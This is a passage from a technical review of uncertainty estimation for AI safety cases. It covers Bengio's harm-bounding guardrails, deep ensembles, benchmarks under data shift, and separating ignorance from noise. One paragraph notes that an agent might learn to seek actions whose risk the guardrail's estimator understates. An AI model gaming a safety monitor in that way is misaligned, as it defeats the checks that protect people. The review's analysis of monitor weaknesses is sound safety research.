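With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior. Since $\tilde\tau$ maximizes the product of posterior and predicted harm, its product is at least as large as the true theory's. Its posterior is no larger than the true theory's, so its predicted harm must be at least as large. The theorem establishes that a sufficient amount of data exists, but not how much that is.

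The second result does not assume independent draws, which are unrealistic when an agent's actions change the data it receives. It uses the fact that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior of the true theory never falls below $\delta$ times its prior $P(\tau^*)$. Given a number $\alpha<\delta P(\tau^*)$, the method ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the combined posterior of itself and the theories ranked above it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory stays in this set at all times, so the highest harm probability predicted by any theory in the set is an upper bound on the true probability of harm. A guardrail that blocks every action for which this bound exceeds a threshold will therefore, with probability at least $1-\delta$, never allow an action whose true probability of harm exceeds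 that threshold.

If the true theory has a prior probability of one in a million and the developers want 99% certainty, $\alpha$ has to be below $10^{-8}$, which is low enough that the committee includes some very odd theories. Nobody knows the true theory's prior probability in advance, either.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a toy problem, a slot machine with ten arms that explodes if the payout is too high. A hidden string of ten binary digits determines the average payouts, so there are 1,024 theories, all equally likely at the start. For 95% certainty, $\alpha$ would have to be below about 0.00005. With $\alpha$ near zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With middling values, for which the theorem gives no useful guarantee, the results resembled those of a guardrail that used the Bayesian average. With large values,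 the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of the most dangerous arms, those with a 50% chance of exploding, though it overestimated the risk of arms in general.

The choice of threshold also matters. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths when it accepted actions with up to a 10% chance of harm, because 25 actions in a row, each with a 10% chance, lead to an explosion 93% of the time.

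Both proofs fail if the prior excludes the true theory. For independent data, the posterior then concentrates on the theories whose predictions come closest to the observations. The cautious choice among these theories bounds only the harm they predict. The actual harm can be greater, because a theory may match everyday observations very well and still be wrong about a rare disaster. Even if the prior includes the true theory, a false one can fit the observations equally well and be wrong about harm. Bengio and colleagues describe one theory on which $H$ means that harm occurred and another on which $H$ means that somebody recorded harm. No observation can distinguish the two as long as the records are accurate, just as no training digit constrains the weight of a dead pixel. Taking the maximum over both theories is then sounder than averaging them, provided that $\alpha$ is small enough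 to keep both in the set.

An approximate posterior breaks the proofs at a different step, because it can give the true theory too little weight. That theory can then drop out of the kept set, and the maximum over the set is no longer a bound. Bengio and colleagues list this among their open problems, and add that an agent might learn to look for actions whose risk the estimator understates. They also warn that approximating the kept set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, a post about the paper, Bengio is optimistic because estimates can approach the true posterior as computing power grows, which would make the system safer. The HMC experiments suggest some caution. In those experiments, a great deal of computing power brought the estimate closer to the posterior, but the answers on unfamiliar inputs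 got worse because the prior was poor in regions the data didn't cover.

Later work has built on the idea without closing these gaps. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict instead of pursuing goals. Its posterior over theories would favour simple ones consistent with the data. In July 2026, LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit working on safe-by-design AI, released a mathematical framework for such a system from Bengio's team. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the framework as a formal safety case.

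That framework, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), allows for estimation error by leaving a margin. The system withholds a prediction if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm, compared with abstaining, by at least a threshold that developers are to set conservatively. (A rise of 0.7 in log-odds roughly doubles the odds.) This is sensible engineering, but an assessor then needs evidence of how large the estimation error can get in use, including on inputs unlike any that the developers tested. Image classifiers did badly on unfamiliar inputs even with a far better posterior than is practical to compute.

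### What a safety case can take from this

The calibration claim has the best support, but only for inputs like those in training. Bayesian averages on ordinary CIFAR-10 images were well calibrated and, if anything, slightly underconfident, which is safer than overconfidence. An assessor should accept the claim for the approximation the product uses if it has been tested on the product's own inputs, but should not extend the claim to corrupted inputs just because the method is Bayesian.

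Ranking is plausible for familiar inputs, but accuracy, likelihood and ECE do not establish it.

For detecting unfamiliar inputs, the evidence supports the narrow claim that a last-layer Laplace approximation limits confidence on inputs extremely far from the training data, given two classes and a suitable prior variance. On realistic unfamiliar images, the Bayesian score works modestly better than ordinary confidence and can do much worse than a dedicated detector.

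Nothing here establishes separation, and the dead pixels are a reason to doubt it, because part of the spread among sampled networks reflects only the width of the chosen prior.

The one-sided form of the harm bound has a coverage theorem, which assumes that the prior includes the truth, that $\alpha$ is small enough, and that the posterior is exact or its error has a known limit. All three assumptions can hold for a slot machine with 1,024 possible settings, but for a system that acts in the open world, each would need its own safety argument.

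## Deep ensembles when the data shift

Deep ensembles are the simplest alternative to Bayesian neural networks and need no sampling algorithm. They outperformed HMC in the CIFAR-10 corruption tests with a tiny fraction of the computation.

### Training the same network several times

All $M$ networks in a deep ensemble have the same architecture and the same training data. Only chance makes them different: each starts from its own random weights and goes through the training examples in its own random order. If network $m$ gives label $y$ the probability $p_m(y\mid x)$ for input $x$, the ensemble's prediction is the plain average

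$$\bar p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(y\mid x).$$

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced deep ensembles in 2017. According to *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024), they tried ensembles of 5 to 15 networks and found that five already improved significantly on a single network, while going beyond ten added little. An ensemble of $M$ networks needs $M$ times as much computation for training and prediction, and $M$ times as much storage, as a single network.

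Averaging the members' probabilities gives an ensemble a Brier score that is never worse than the members' average score, and is better only where the members differ. Suppose three sign readers give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 that a photograph contains a construction sign, and it does. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.137. The ensemble predicts 0.7, with a squared error of 0.09. The improvement of 0.047 equals the variance of the three probabilities, and this equality holds for every input, familiar or not.

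Near the training data they differ little, because training has fitted them all to the same labels. Further away, the labels constrain the outputs less and the random starting weights matter more. Engineers therefore use disagreement between members as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. The usual measure splits the entropy $H$ of the averaged prediction, which is zero when one label has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out:

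$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{KL}(p_m\,\|\,\bar p).$$

The first term is the members' average uncertainty, which many researchers label aleatoric. The second is their average distance from the ensemble's prediction, which they label epistemic. Two networks that both output 0.5 have the same average prediction as two that output 0.99 and 0.01, so the total entropy is one bit in both cases. Disagreement accounts for none of that bit in the first pair and 0.92 of it in the second.

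### Bayesian or frequentist

A deep ensemble resembles a Bayesian model average with only a few samples. Gillis and Trappenberg still rate it the gold standard among uncertainty methods. They credit its success to separate training runs ending in different regions of good weights, whereas many approximations that need less compute explore only one. The resemblance to Bayesian inference is loose, because a deep ensemble gives equal weight to whatever solutions training reached, without checking how plausible they are under a prior.

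Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, propose a frequentist reading based on the bootstrap, a classical technique that imitates fresh data by randomly reweighting existing examples. They prove that retraining on many reweighted copies and measuring the disagreement gives an estimate that approaches the Bayesian epistemic uncertainty as the data grow. They then split this estimate into a part that comes from the reweighting and a part that comes from the random seed of each training run. A deep ensemble varies only the seed, so it can capture only the second part.

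To measure how much that leaves out, they trained ensembles on reweighted copies of four datasets: CIFAR-10, the much larger photograph collection ImageNet, 900 images of skin lesions, and news articles. The data part was about 0.2 times the size of the seed part on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 to 0.55 times on the other three. An ordinary ensemble's disagreement closely tracked the seed part, so by these figures it misses roughly a sixth of the combined estimate on CIFAR-10 and a third on the others.

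This is a respectable defence of ensembles. Oddly, though, Jain and Bates conclude that engineers may reduce epistemic uncertainty more by enlarging the ensemble than by collecting data, even though more data is supposed to reduce this kind of uncertainty. High disagreement about a photograph is then weak evidence that more photographs like it would help. The proof also assumes plentiful data and a network that can represent the true probabilities exactly, with a single identifiable setting of the weights. Jain and Bates acknowledge that the assumptions about the network look tenuous in deep learning.

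### The 2019 comparison

Deep ensembles owe much of their reputation to a Google benchmark. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on 80 corrupted versions of each test set (the same 16 kinds of corruption as in the HMC study, each at five strengths). They compared ensembles of ten networks with a single network, dropout, variational inference and temperature scaling.

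Temperature scaling is the standard cheap repair for overconfidence. After training, one divides the network's raw scores $z_k$ by a single number $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_T(y=k\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Engineers choose the temperature $T$ that gives the best logarithmic loss on held-out data. Adjusting $T$ changes the network's confidence but never the label it chooses. For example, if two classes have scores of 4 and 2, the network's confidence is 0.88 with $T=1$ and 0.73 with $T=2$.

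Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary test images, but its calibration error rose steeply as the corruption grew stronger. This is expected, because $T$ is fitted to clean images and stays fixed while the overconfidence grows. The table gives the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the ECE across the 80 corrupted versions.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.057 / 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.057 / 0.102 / 0.164 |
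| Temperature scaling | 0.022 / 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.031 / 0.072 / 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.021 / 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.017 / 0.043 / 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 / 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.022 / 0.032 / 0.053 |

The ensemble's advantage was in the upper quartile, where the damage was worst. Dropout was slightly better on both datasets when the corruption was mild. The ensemble also got worse under corruption, and its confidence was off by 11 points or more on a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets. Larger ensembles, of up to 50 networks, did better still, but five networks gave most of the gain.

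The ranking did not hold for every kind of data. Ovadia and colleagues also predicted clicks on advertisements, and simulated shift by replacing categories in the data with random ones. On this task, the ensemble's median ECE was 0.100 and the single network's was 0.097. The ensemble still had the better Brier score over most of the range of shift, so its predictions were better overall but not better calibrated. Temperature scaling did worse than no correction.

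Inputs that belonged to none of the known classes were harder. When networks trained on MNIST digits received images of letters from notMNIST, most methods gave confident answers. Variational inference did not, but it was hard to get working on larger problems. Ovadia and colleagues also trained models on DNA from ten classes of bacteria, then tested them on sequences from those classes and 60 others. Ensembles did best again, yet fewer than 65% of their predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right.

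### The same question in 2026

The 2019 networks were small by later standards, and newer methods have since appeared. In November 2026, Hofman, Damke and colleagues compared more than 20 methods on ImageNet in *probly*, a software package with a benchmark. Their rejection test discards the most uncertain cases and averages the accuracy on the rest over all rejection rates. They score the detection of unfamiliar images by the area under the ROC curve. "Near" unfamiliar images show objects that resemble ImageNet's 1,000 classes but belong to none of them, and "far" ones are textures and wildlife photographs.

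| Method | Rejecting errors | Near detection | Far detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Same ten networks, interval measure | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| Posterior network | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 |

A single network rejects its own errors almost as well as an ensemble of ten, which raised average accuracy by less than one point. The ensemble is clearly better on far images, but temperature scaling achieves more than half of that improvement with almost no extra computation. On near images, the ensemble gains 0.006 and temperature scaling gains slightly more.

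The last two rows show evidential methods, which train one network to output a distribution over probabilities so that it can represent ignorance in a single pass. This would be useful in a car with little spare computing power. On ImageNet, both methods did worse than the plain network on all three tests, and the posterior network was barely better than chance at detection.

The interval measure uses the ensemble's existing networks. For each class, it takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives, then scores an image by how much the entropy can vary within those ranges. Changing the formula alone raised near detection more than adding nine networks had. An assessor who reads that a product "uses a deep ensemble" therefore needs to know which score the monitor computes.

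The ImageNet figures may understate what ensembles can do, because all ten members started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the randomness of further training. On CIFAR-10, where Hofman and colleagues trained each member from its own random start, the ensemble raised near detection from 0.872 to 0.901. The two datasets differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the shared start limited the ImageNet ensemble. But many companies now build on one pretrained model, and an ensemble of fine-tuned copies has less variety than one whose members were trained from separate random starts.

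### Would one bigger network do?

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one member, so its advantage may come only from its size. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared an ensemble of four ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with a single network four times as wide. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on the usual test images and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. They also tended to improve on the same images, as the gain from ensembling and the gain from widening had a correlation of 0.81 across the usual images and 0.76 across the new ones.

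Their second result is stronger evidence against treating disagreement as a special signal. Members disagreed more on shifted images, but each member was also less confident on them. When Abe and colleagues compared ordinary and shifted images with the same average single-network uncertainty, the disagreement was nearly identical, so it added little to what the members' individual confidence already showed. When they checked exact Bayesian inference, by contrast, its spread was higher on unfamiliar inputs even at an equal level of noise. They conclude that ensemble members are not true posterior samples.

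Ovadia and colleagues had already tested the effect of size by doubling the number of filters in their CIFAR-10 networks, and found no improvement in accuracy or calibration under medium and strong corruption. This is compatible with the finding of Abe and colleagues, who compare an ensemble with a single network that matches it on ordinary data, because doubling the width does not necessarily produce such a match. Abe and colleagues concede that finding the right single model is not always straightforward, and that ensembling is still a reliable way to improve an existing network. Their shifted test sets contain only known classes, so they leave open whether disagreement between ensemble members helps when an object belongs to none of those classes.

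*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) offers a theoretical explanation for the similarity. Dern and colleagues study random-feature models, which are like neural networks in which only the last layer is trained and the earlier layers keep their random starting values. A model with more features than training examples can fit the data perfectly. They prove that the average of infinitely many such models makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. In a demonstration with six data points, they saw no difference between the average of 10,000 models and the infinitely wide model.

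The variance among members therefore equals the expected squared difference between the predictions of one finite model and the infinitely wide one. On this account, disagreement measures how much a prediction would change if the network were larger, and cannot in general be interpreted as ignorance about the world. Earlier theory supported a more favorable interpretation because it assumed that the random features follow a Gaussian distribution. Under that assumption, the variance is proportional to the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, a model that many researchers treat as a standard for uncertainty estimates.

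This is hard to reconcile with Jain and Bates, who argue that disagreement between ensemble members makes up most of the correct uncertainty estimate. But their proof requires abundant data relative to the model, while the proof about random features requires more parameters than data, which is closer to how people train large networks. However, random-feature models never learn their features, and Dern and colleagues found a weaker version of the pattern in real networks. The dispute is unsettled, so a safety case should not assume that either side is right.

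### Disagreement that shrinks

If very wide networks all approach the same predictor, the members of an ensemble of large networks should disagree less. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, first tested a case where disagreement has to shrink. He divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into smaller ensembles, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. As the groups grow, each group's average approaches the average over all possible networks, so the disagreement between groups has to vanish. Disagreement did shrink on photographs of house numbers, which none of the networks had seen in training, and detection of those photographs as unfamiliar slowly got worse.

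Kirsch suspects that a wide network is a hidden ensemble whose internal averaging has the same effect. When he made a small digit classifier wider, ten copies of it disagreed less about ordinary digits, ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same. He notes that other explanations could also account for this result.

Kirsch's own results are also a partial counterargument. The disagreement shrank for familiar images too, and the ability to tell clothing from digits improved slightly with width. However, he cites an earlier study by Fellaji and Pennerath in which detection deteriorated markedly on CIFAR-10, so the improvement may not carry over to other datasets. Kirsch also picked out ten sub-networks inside the widest classifier, and their disagreement nearly matched that of ten separately trained networks. The sub-networks were still worse at detection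 than the wide network's ordinary confidence.

The absolute level of disagreement matters for a runtime monitor because the alarm has a fixed threshold. Suppose engineers set the threshold at 0.2 bits and later replace the networks with wider ones. Unfamiliar inputs may still score higher than familiar ones, but if they now score 0.1 bits, the alarm will not sound. Engineers have to set the threshold again after each change of model, using labelled familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

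### Errors that all members share

Ten networks trained on the same wrongly labelled signs will tend to learn the same mistake, and then their disagreement is close to zero. A change confined to dead pixels also causes little disagreement, because every member has small weights on those pixels, which also help it withstand corruption there.

In the probly benchmark, Hofman and colleagues tried a disagreement score that is zero whenever all members choose the same top label. Detection on each of the four sets of unfamiliar images was five to seven points lower than with the entropy formula, because members chose the same label for most inputs, including unfamiliar ones. The entropy formula mostly detects differences in how sure the members are of a shared answer.

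A more direct test uses images that many people have labelled, so that the shares of their votes approximate the true distribution of outcomes. If an ensemble's spread represented its epistemic uncertainty properly, some weighted average of the members' predictions would usually reproduce that distribution. With ten-member ensembles, this was possible for 27% of a set of MRI scans, 23% of a set of synthetic shapes and 3% of a set of microscope images of mouse bone. The criterion is strict, since an ensemble fails if every annotator chooses the same label and every member gives that label 98%. But the averaged prediction also put about 17 to 22 percentage points of probability on the wrong labels, and the error the members shared was often larger than the differences between them.

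Mixing architectures, an obvious remedy, evidently does not make up for what the members' shared training data lack. Abe and colleagues combined networks of different designs but similar accuracy and tested them on shifted images. The mixed ensembles did about as well as their performance on ordinary images predicted, following the same trend as single networks. Training members on separately collected data might make up for the gaps, but it would require more data collection.

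### Which claims ensembles support

The best-supported claim about deep ensembles is that their uncertainty can rank predictions by how likely they are to be wrong. Evidence from large datasets and repeated runs shows that rejecting the cases an ensemble is least certain about removes errors on familiar data. A single network can already do most of this, however, so a safety case should compare the ensemble with a single network before counting it as an extra safeguard.

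Ensembles stay better calibrated under shift than most alternatives, provided the shift resembles image corruption and the objects still belong to known classes. An assessor could accept the claim "confidence stays within about five points of accuracy" for the kinds and strengths of blur, fog and noise that the developers tested. The results on the advertising data rule out a general claim that ensembles stay calibrated.

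With a far-detection score of 0.82, the ensemble still ranks 18% of random pairs the wrong way round, and it does worse on near images. This can justify a monitor as one layer of protection among several, but not as the only protection against unknown objects. The developers also have to measure the rate of missed cases at the alarm threshold, because the score does not give it.

Researchers dispute whether ensembles can, in theory, separate ignorance from other uncertainty, and the practical evidence is mixed. Hofman and colleagues used ensembles to choose which examples to label next, a task where choosing by ignorance should work best. On one synthetic tabular dataset, average accuracy was 78% when examples were chosen by disagreement between ensemble members, 86% when they were chosen by total uncertainty, and 88% for a single network with randomly chosen examples. On a tabular dataset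 of letter shapes, disagreement and total uncertainty did equally well.

The spread of the ensemble members' predictions does not by itself support the coverage claim. The tests with human votes are evidence against treating the range of those predictions as an interval that contains the true probability.

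## Tests of whether methods can separate ignorance from noise

Engineers can't use the epistemic and aleatoric figures to choose between collecting more photographs and replacing a blurred camera unless the first measures the model's ignorance and the second measures noise in the data.

### Two coins with the same total uncertainty

The entropy formula for ensembles counts the members' average entropy as noise and the rest of the total entropy as ignorance. This remainder equals the mutual information between the label and the member, which is how much one would expect to learn about the label by finding out which member is right.

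Suppose one coin is fair and another has either two heads or two tails, and nobody knows which. The best forecast for the next toss is 50% heads for both coins, so the total entropy is one bit in each case. If an ensemble represents the fair coin correctly, every member gives heads a 50% probability. Each member's entropy is then one bit, and the formula counts the whole bit as noise. For the trick coin, half of the members give heads a probability of 0% and the other half give it 100%. Each member's entropy is zero, so the formula counts the whole bit as ignorance. One toss of the trick coin removes that ignorance, but further tosses of the fair coin do not reduce the noise.

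The formula uses only the members' outputs. If every member of an ensemble has learned nothing and so gives 50% for every photograph, the formula attributes one bit of uncertainty to noise and none to ignorance, when it should do the opposite.

For models that predict a number, variance takes the place of entropy. If member $m$ of $M$ predicts a mean $\mu_m$ with noise variance $\sigma_m^2$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means, then

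$$\text{total variance}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

For example, two members estimate the distance to a sign as 40 and 60 metres, each with a noise standard deviation of 5 metres. The aleatoric variance is 25, the epistemic variance is 100 and the total is 125. Two members that both estimate 50 metres with a noise standard deviation of 11.2 metres have the same total variance, but all of it is aleatoric.

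*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2024) derives measures of noise and ignorance from proper scoring rules. The choice of rule can change which input appears less well understood. Suppose two members of an ensemble give probabilities of 30% and 70% for one photograph, and 0% and 30% for another. The logarithmic score gives mutual information as the measure of ignorance, which is 0.12 bits for the first photograph and 0.17 for the second. The Brier score gives the variance of the members' probabilities, which is 0.04 for the first and 0.02 for the second, so the order reverses.

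### Competing definitions of ignorance

Researchers mostly agree that noise is the error that would remain even for someone who knew the true relation between inputs and outcomes. They disagree about how to define ignorance. Many Bayesians identify it with the spread of a model's posterior, while others define it as excess risk, which is how much worse the model's prediction is than the best possible one.

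Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, object to measuring ignorance by either posterior spread or excess risk. Posterior spread can be tiny when the model is wrong, because it measures only how much the model's own candidate predictions differ. Excess risk can be zero by luck. A model with three training examples may happen to predict the right value, but nobody could know that from three examples, so it seems odd to say that no ignorance remains.

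Their alternative starts from a reference posterior, the one that an ideal reasoner would reach from the training data with the correct prior, the correct noise model and exact computation. Let $f(x)$ be the true average outcome for input $x$, which the reasoner does not know, and let $m_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be the reasoner's mean estimate of it. If the model in use predicts $\hat a(x)$, its epistemic uncertainty under squared error is

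$$\mathrm{EU}(x)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{ref}}[f(x)]}_{\text{spread of the reference posterior}}+\underbrace{\bigl(\hat a(x)-m_{\text{ref}}(x)\bigr)^2}_{\text{deployment gap}}.$$

The deployment gap is the part that comes from flaws in the model, such as a poor architecture or unfinished training. Adding the noise variance to this sum gives the "posterior risk".

The definitions can give very different values for a single prediction. Suppose the ideal reasoner estimates a distance as 50 metres with a standard deviation of 4, the predictions of an ensemble's members average 53 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the true distance is 53 metres. The ensemble's variance is 0.25 and its excess risk is 0, but its epistemic uncertainty by the new definition is $16+9=25$.

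### The 2024 benchmark

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested 19 uncertainty methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and the results led them to question the two-way split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Twelve of the methods produce several predictions or a distribution over predictions, so the entropy formula can split their uncertainty into these two parts. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the parts was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve. (A rank correlation is 1 when two scores rank the images in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.) On CIFAR-10, the correlation was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. Images with a high epistemic score almost always had a high aleatoric score too, so the two scores carried nearly the same information.

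Some of this correlation is unavoidable. Ambiguous images are rare in ImageNet, so networks train on few of them, and both ignorance and noise should be higher for these images. To estimate the unavoidable part, Mucsányi and colleagues treated disagreement between human annotators as the true noise and found that its correlation with the models' epistemic estimates was at most 0.45. This limit is rough because it depends on epistemic estimates whose quality is in doubt, but it is far below 0.78.

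One pair of scores, an ordinary network's uncertainty and the Mahalanobis distance, did have a correlation of only 0.15. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training images, allowing for the directions in which these vary most. It was the best detector of mildly corrupted images, but it had been tuned on corruption of that strength, and its lead disappeared at the next level. Noise was also hard to estimate. Almost every method's scores had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with the annotators' disagreement.

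Mucsányi and colleagues concluded that no general quantity called uncertainty exists, only a range of tasks that need different scores. Choosing a score to suit the task is sound advice, but the correlations between estimates of ignorance and noise are weaker evidence against the distinction between the two. Accurate estimates will be strongly correlated if ignorance and noise occur in the same places, while two columns of random numbers will have a correlation near zero although neither measures anything. Checking whether either estimate is right requires knowing the true amounts of ignorance and noise.

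### A benchmark with known answers

Real datasets do not include the true function or noise, so in August 2026 Wizgall and colleagues published a benchmark that keeps the inputs of 13 real datasets, such as chemical measurements of wine, and replaces the outcomes. For each task, they drew a random function from a known prior, calculated its values at the training inputs and added noise of known variance. Because the function came from this prior, conditioning the prior on the training examples gives the correct reference posterior. They drew 1,000 functions from that posterior to calculate the true amount of ignorance at each test input.

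They used three families of priors: Gaussian processes, sums of decision trees (which make functions with sudden steps) and small Bayesian neural networks. With only one family, a method that resembled it would have had an advantage in every task. Depending on the task, the noise was constant, rose steadily, peaked in two regions or jumped at a boundary. In half of the tasks, the training data left out the outermost fifth of the inputs. There were 312 combinations, each repeated ten times. The 90% intervals of the reference posteriors contained the true function at 90% of the test inputs, as they should.

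The benchmark compares 17 methods' rankings of the test inputs, by ignorance and by noise, with the true rankings. The rank correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for ignorance and from 0.42 to 0.86 for noise. Two methods did best on both. One fits two Gaussian processes, one to the outcome and one to the noise level. The other, SNGP, is a neural network with limits on its layers that help keep dissimilar inputs apart and an approximate Gaussian process as its last layer.

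An evidential network and a method called DEUP did worst at estimating ignorance. DEUP trains a second network to predict the main network's squared error, then subtracts a single average noise level from that prediction. As a result, any noise above the average is counted as ignorance.

The ranking of methods was fairly stable across priors. Tree-based methods rose about four places when the true function also came from trees, but the three best and two worst methods at estimating ignorance were the same under every prior. All 17 methods tracked the spread of the reference posterior more closely than they tracked the full epistemic uncertainty, which includes the deployment gap. They therefore tended to miss the error in their own predictions.

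A method's estimates of ignorance and noise should be somewhat correlated, because noisy examples reveal less about the underlying function. In the benchmark, the true correlation between noise and the spread of the reference posterior averaged 0.42. A method's excess entanglement is its own correlation minus the true one, so it is positive if the method's estimates are more correlated than the true quantities.

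| Method | Correlation between its two figures | Excess, counting the deployment gap as ignorance | Excess, counting only the reference posterior's spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | +0.10 | −0.07 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.40 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
| SNGP | 0.46 | +0.17 | +0.04 |
| Dropout | 0.50 | +0.24 | +0.08 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | +0.35 | +0.15 |
| Evidential boosted trees | 1.00 | +0.71 | +0.58 |

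Most methods are close to the truth by the narrower definition, and Wizgall and colleagues, including Mucsányi, consider the problem less severe than the 2024 benchmark suggested. The two studies are not directly comparable, because the newer one covers only the prediction of numbers. A network that predicts a number can output its mean and its noise level separately. In a classifier, the same probabilities determine the estimates of both ignorance and noise, which may be one reason the two were so strongly correlated on ImageNet.

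The deep ensemble has one of the lowest entanglement scores, but this does not make its epistemic figure accurate. In a closer study of white wines, Wizgall and colleagues measured how well epistemic figures correlated with the true posterior spread after removing the effect of distance from the training data. The correlation was 0.37 for the ensemble and 0.90 for the pair of Gaussian processes. The ensemble's low entanglement also depended on its output format. The correlation between its epistemic and aleatoric figures rose from 0.36 to 0.53 when its members computed the mean as the product of one output and the noise variance.

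Rank correlations also don't measure size, so an estimate of epistemic uncertainty that is ten times too small for every input gets a perfect score. The outcomes are synthetic, so how well the results apply to a product depends on how closely the three families of priors resemble the functions it will encounter.

### How a wrong model comes to look certain

A model can fail to detect its own error. Suppose the true relation is $y=x^2$, the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the noise variance is 0.09. An engineer fits a straight line to 10,000 examples by Bayesian regression, which also estimates the noise. The best straight line is flat, at a height of 1/3. At $x=1$ the true average is 1, so the prediction is too low by 0.67.

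The posterior covers only straight lines, and 10,000 examples leave almost no doubt about which line fits best. The epistemic standard deviation at $x=1$ is therefore about 0.008, roughly one eightieth of the actual error. The method counts the misfit as noise. It estimates a noise variance of 0.18, half of which comes from curvature that a straight line cannot fit. An engineer who trusted the split would conclude that more data would not help and that the outcome is very noisy. More data would not help this model, but a curved model would remove half of the supposed noise.

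Comparing two models by their epistemic uncertainty can therefore favour the less accurate one. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) points out that a model that can fit more kinds of function has more epistemic uncertainty. With the same data, a model that allowed curves would have a wider posterior than the straight line but a far smaller error.

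The deployment gap would reveal the straight line's error, since an ideal reasoner would have predicted a value near 1. But the gap is known only in simulation, because nobody has the reference posterior on a real road. Wizgall and colleagues offer their definition as a standard for testing methods, not as something a product could calculate in use.

### Why training cannot reward honest doubt

Evidential methods try to train a network to report its ignorance accurately, much as proper scoring rules reward accurate probabilities. The network outputs a distribution $Q$ over the possible values of a probability $\theta$ (such as a coin's chance of heads), and $Q$ should be wide when the network's ignorance is high. Several of these methods train the network on an ordinary loss averaged over $Q$.

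Bengs and colleagues use a coin to show what goes wrong. Suppose it has come up heads in 7 of 10 tosses. With the Brier score, the average loss of a report $Q$ with mean $\bar\theta$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\bigl[0.7(1-\theta)^2+0.3\,\theta^2\bigr]=(\bar\theta-0.7)^2+\mathrm{Var}_Q(\theta)+0.21.$$

Any spread in the reported distribution over $\theta$ adds its variance to the loss. The report with the lowest loss therefore puts all its weight on $\theta=0.7$, whether after ten tosses or ten million. The same happens with the logarithmic loss.

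The usual remedy is to add a penalty for departing from a uniform $Q$. The penalty's weight, which engineers choose, then largely determines how much ignorance $Q$ represents. Bengs and colleagues simulated ten tosses of a fair coin and measured the entropy of the best $Q$ on a scale from 0 (complete certainty) to 9.97 (complete ignorance). With the same amount of data each time, the entropy was 0 at a penalty weight of 0.00001, 7.4 at 0.1 and 9.96 at 10. The three values were almost the same for a coin with a 5% chance of heads.

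A cleverer loss function cannot solve the problem. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), the same three researchers consider any loss $L(\hat Q,y)$ that compares a reported distribution $\hat Q$ with a single outcome $y$. If a forecaster's real belief is $Q$, with mean $\bar\theta$, the loss she expects from reporting $\hat Q$ is

$$\bar\theta\,L(\hat Q,\text{heads})+(1-\bar\theta)\,L(\hat Q,\text{tails}).$$

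Her expected loss depends on her belief only through its mean. The mean is 0.5 for both the fair coin and the trick coin, so the same report is best for both, and no loss can reward her for saying which kind of doubt she has. Their theorem is stronger. Under broad conditions on the loss, some honest reports do strictly worse than a dishonest one, both in classification and in predicting numbers.

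The result does not rule out Bayesian networks or ensembles, because neither learns its spread from a loss on that spread. But Bengs and colleagues conclude that estimating a model's ignorance requires a prior, which influences the estimate. A safety case that relies on an estimate of epistemic uncertainty therefore needs to include a justification for the prior as well as the training data.

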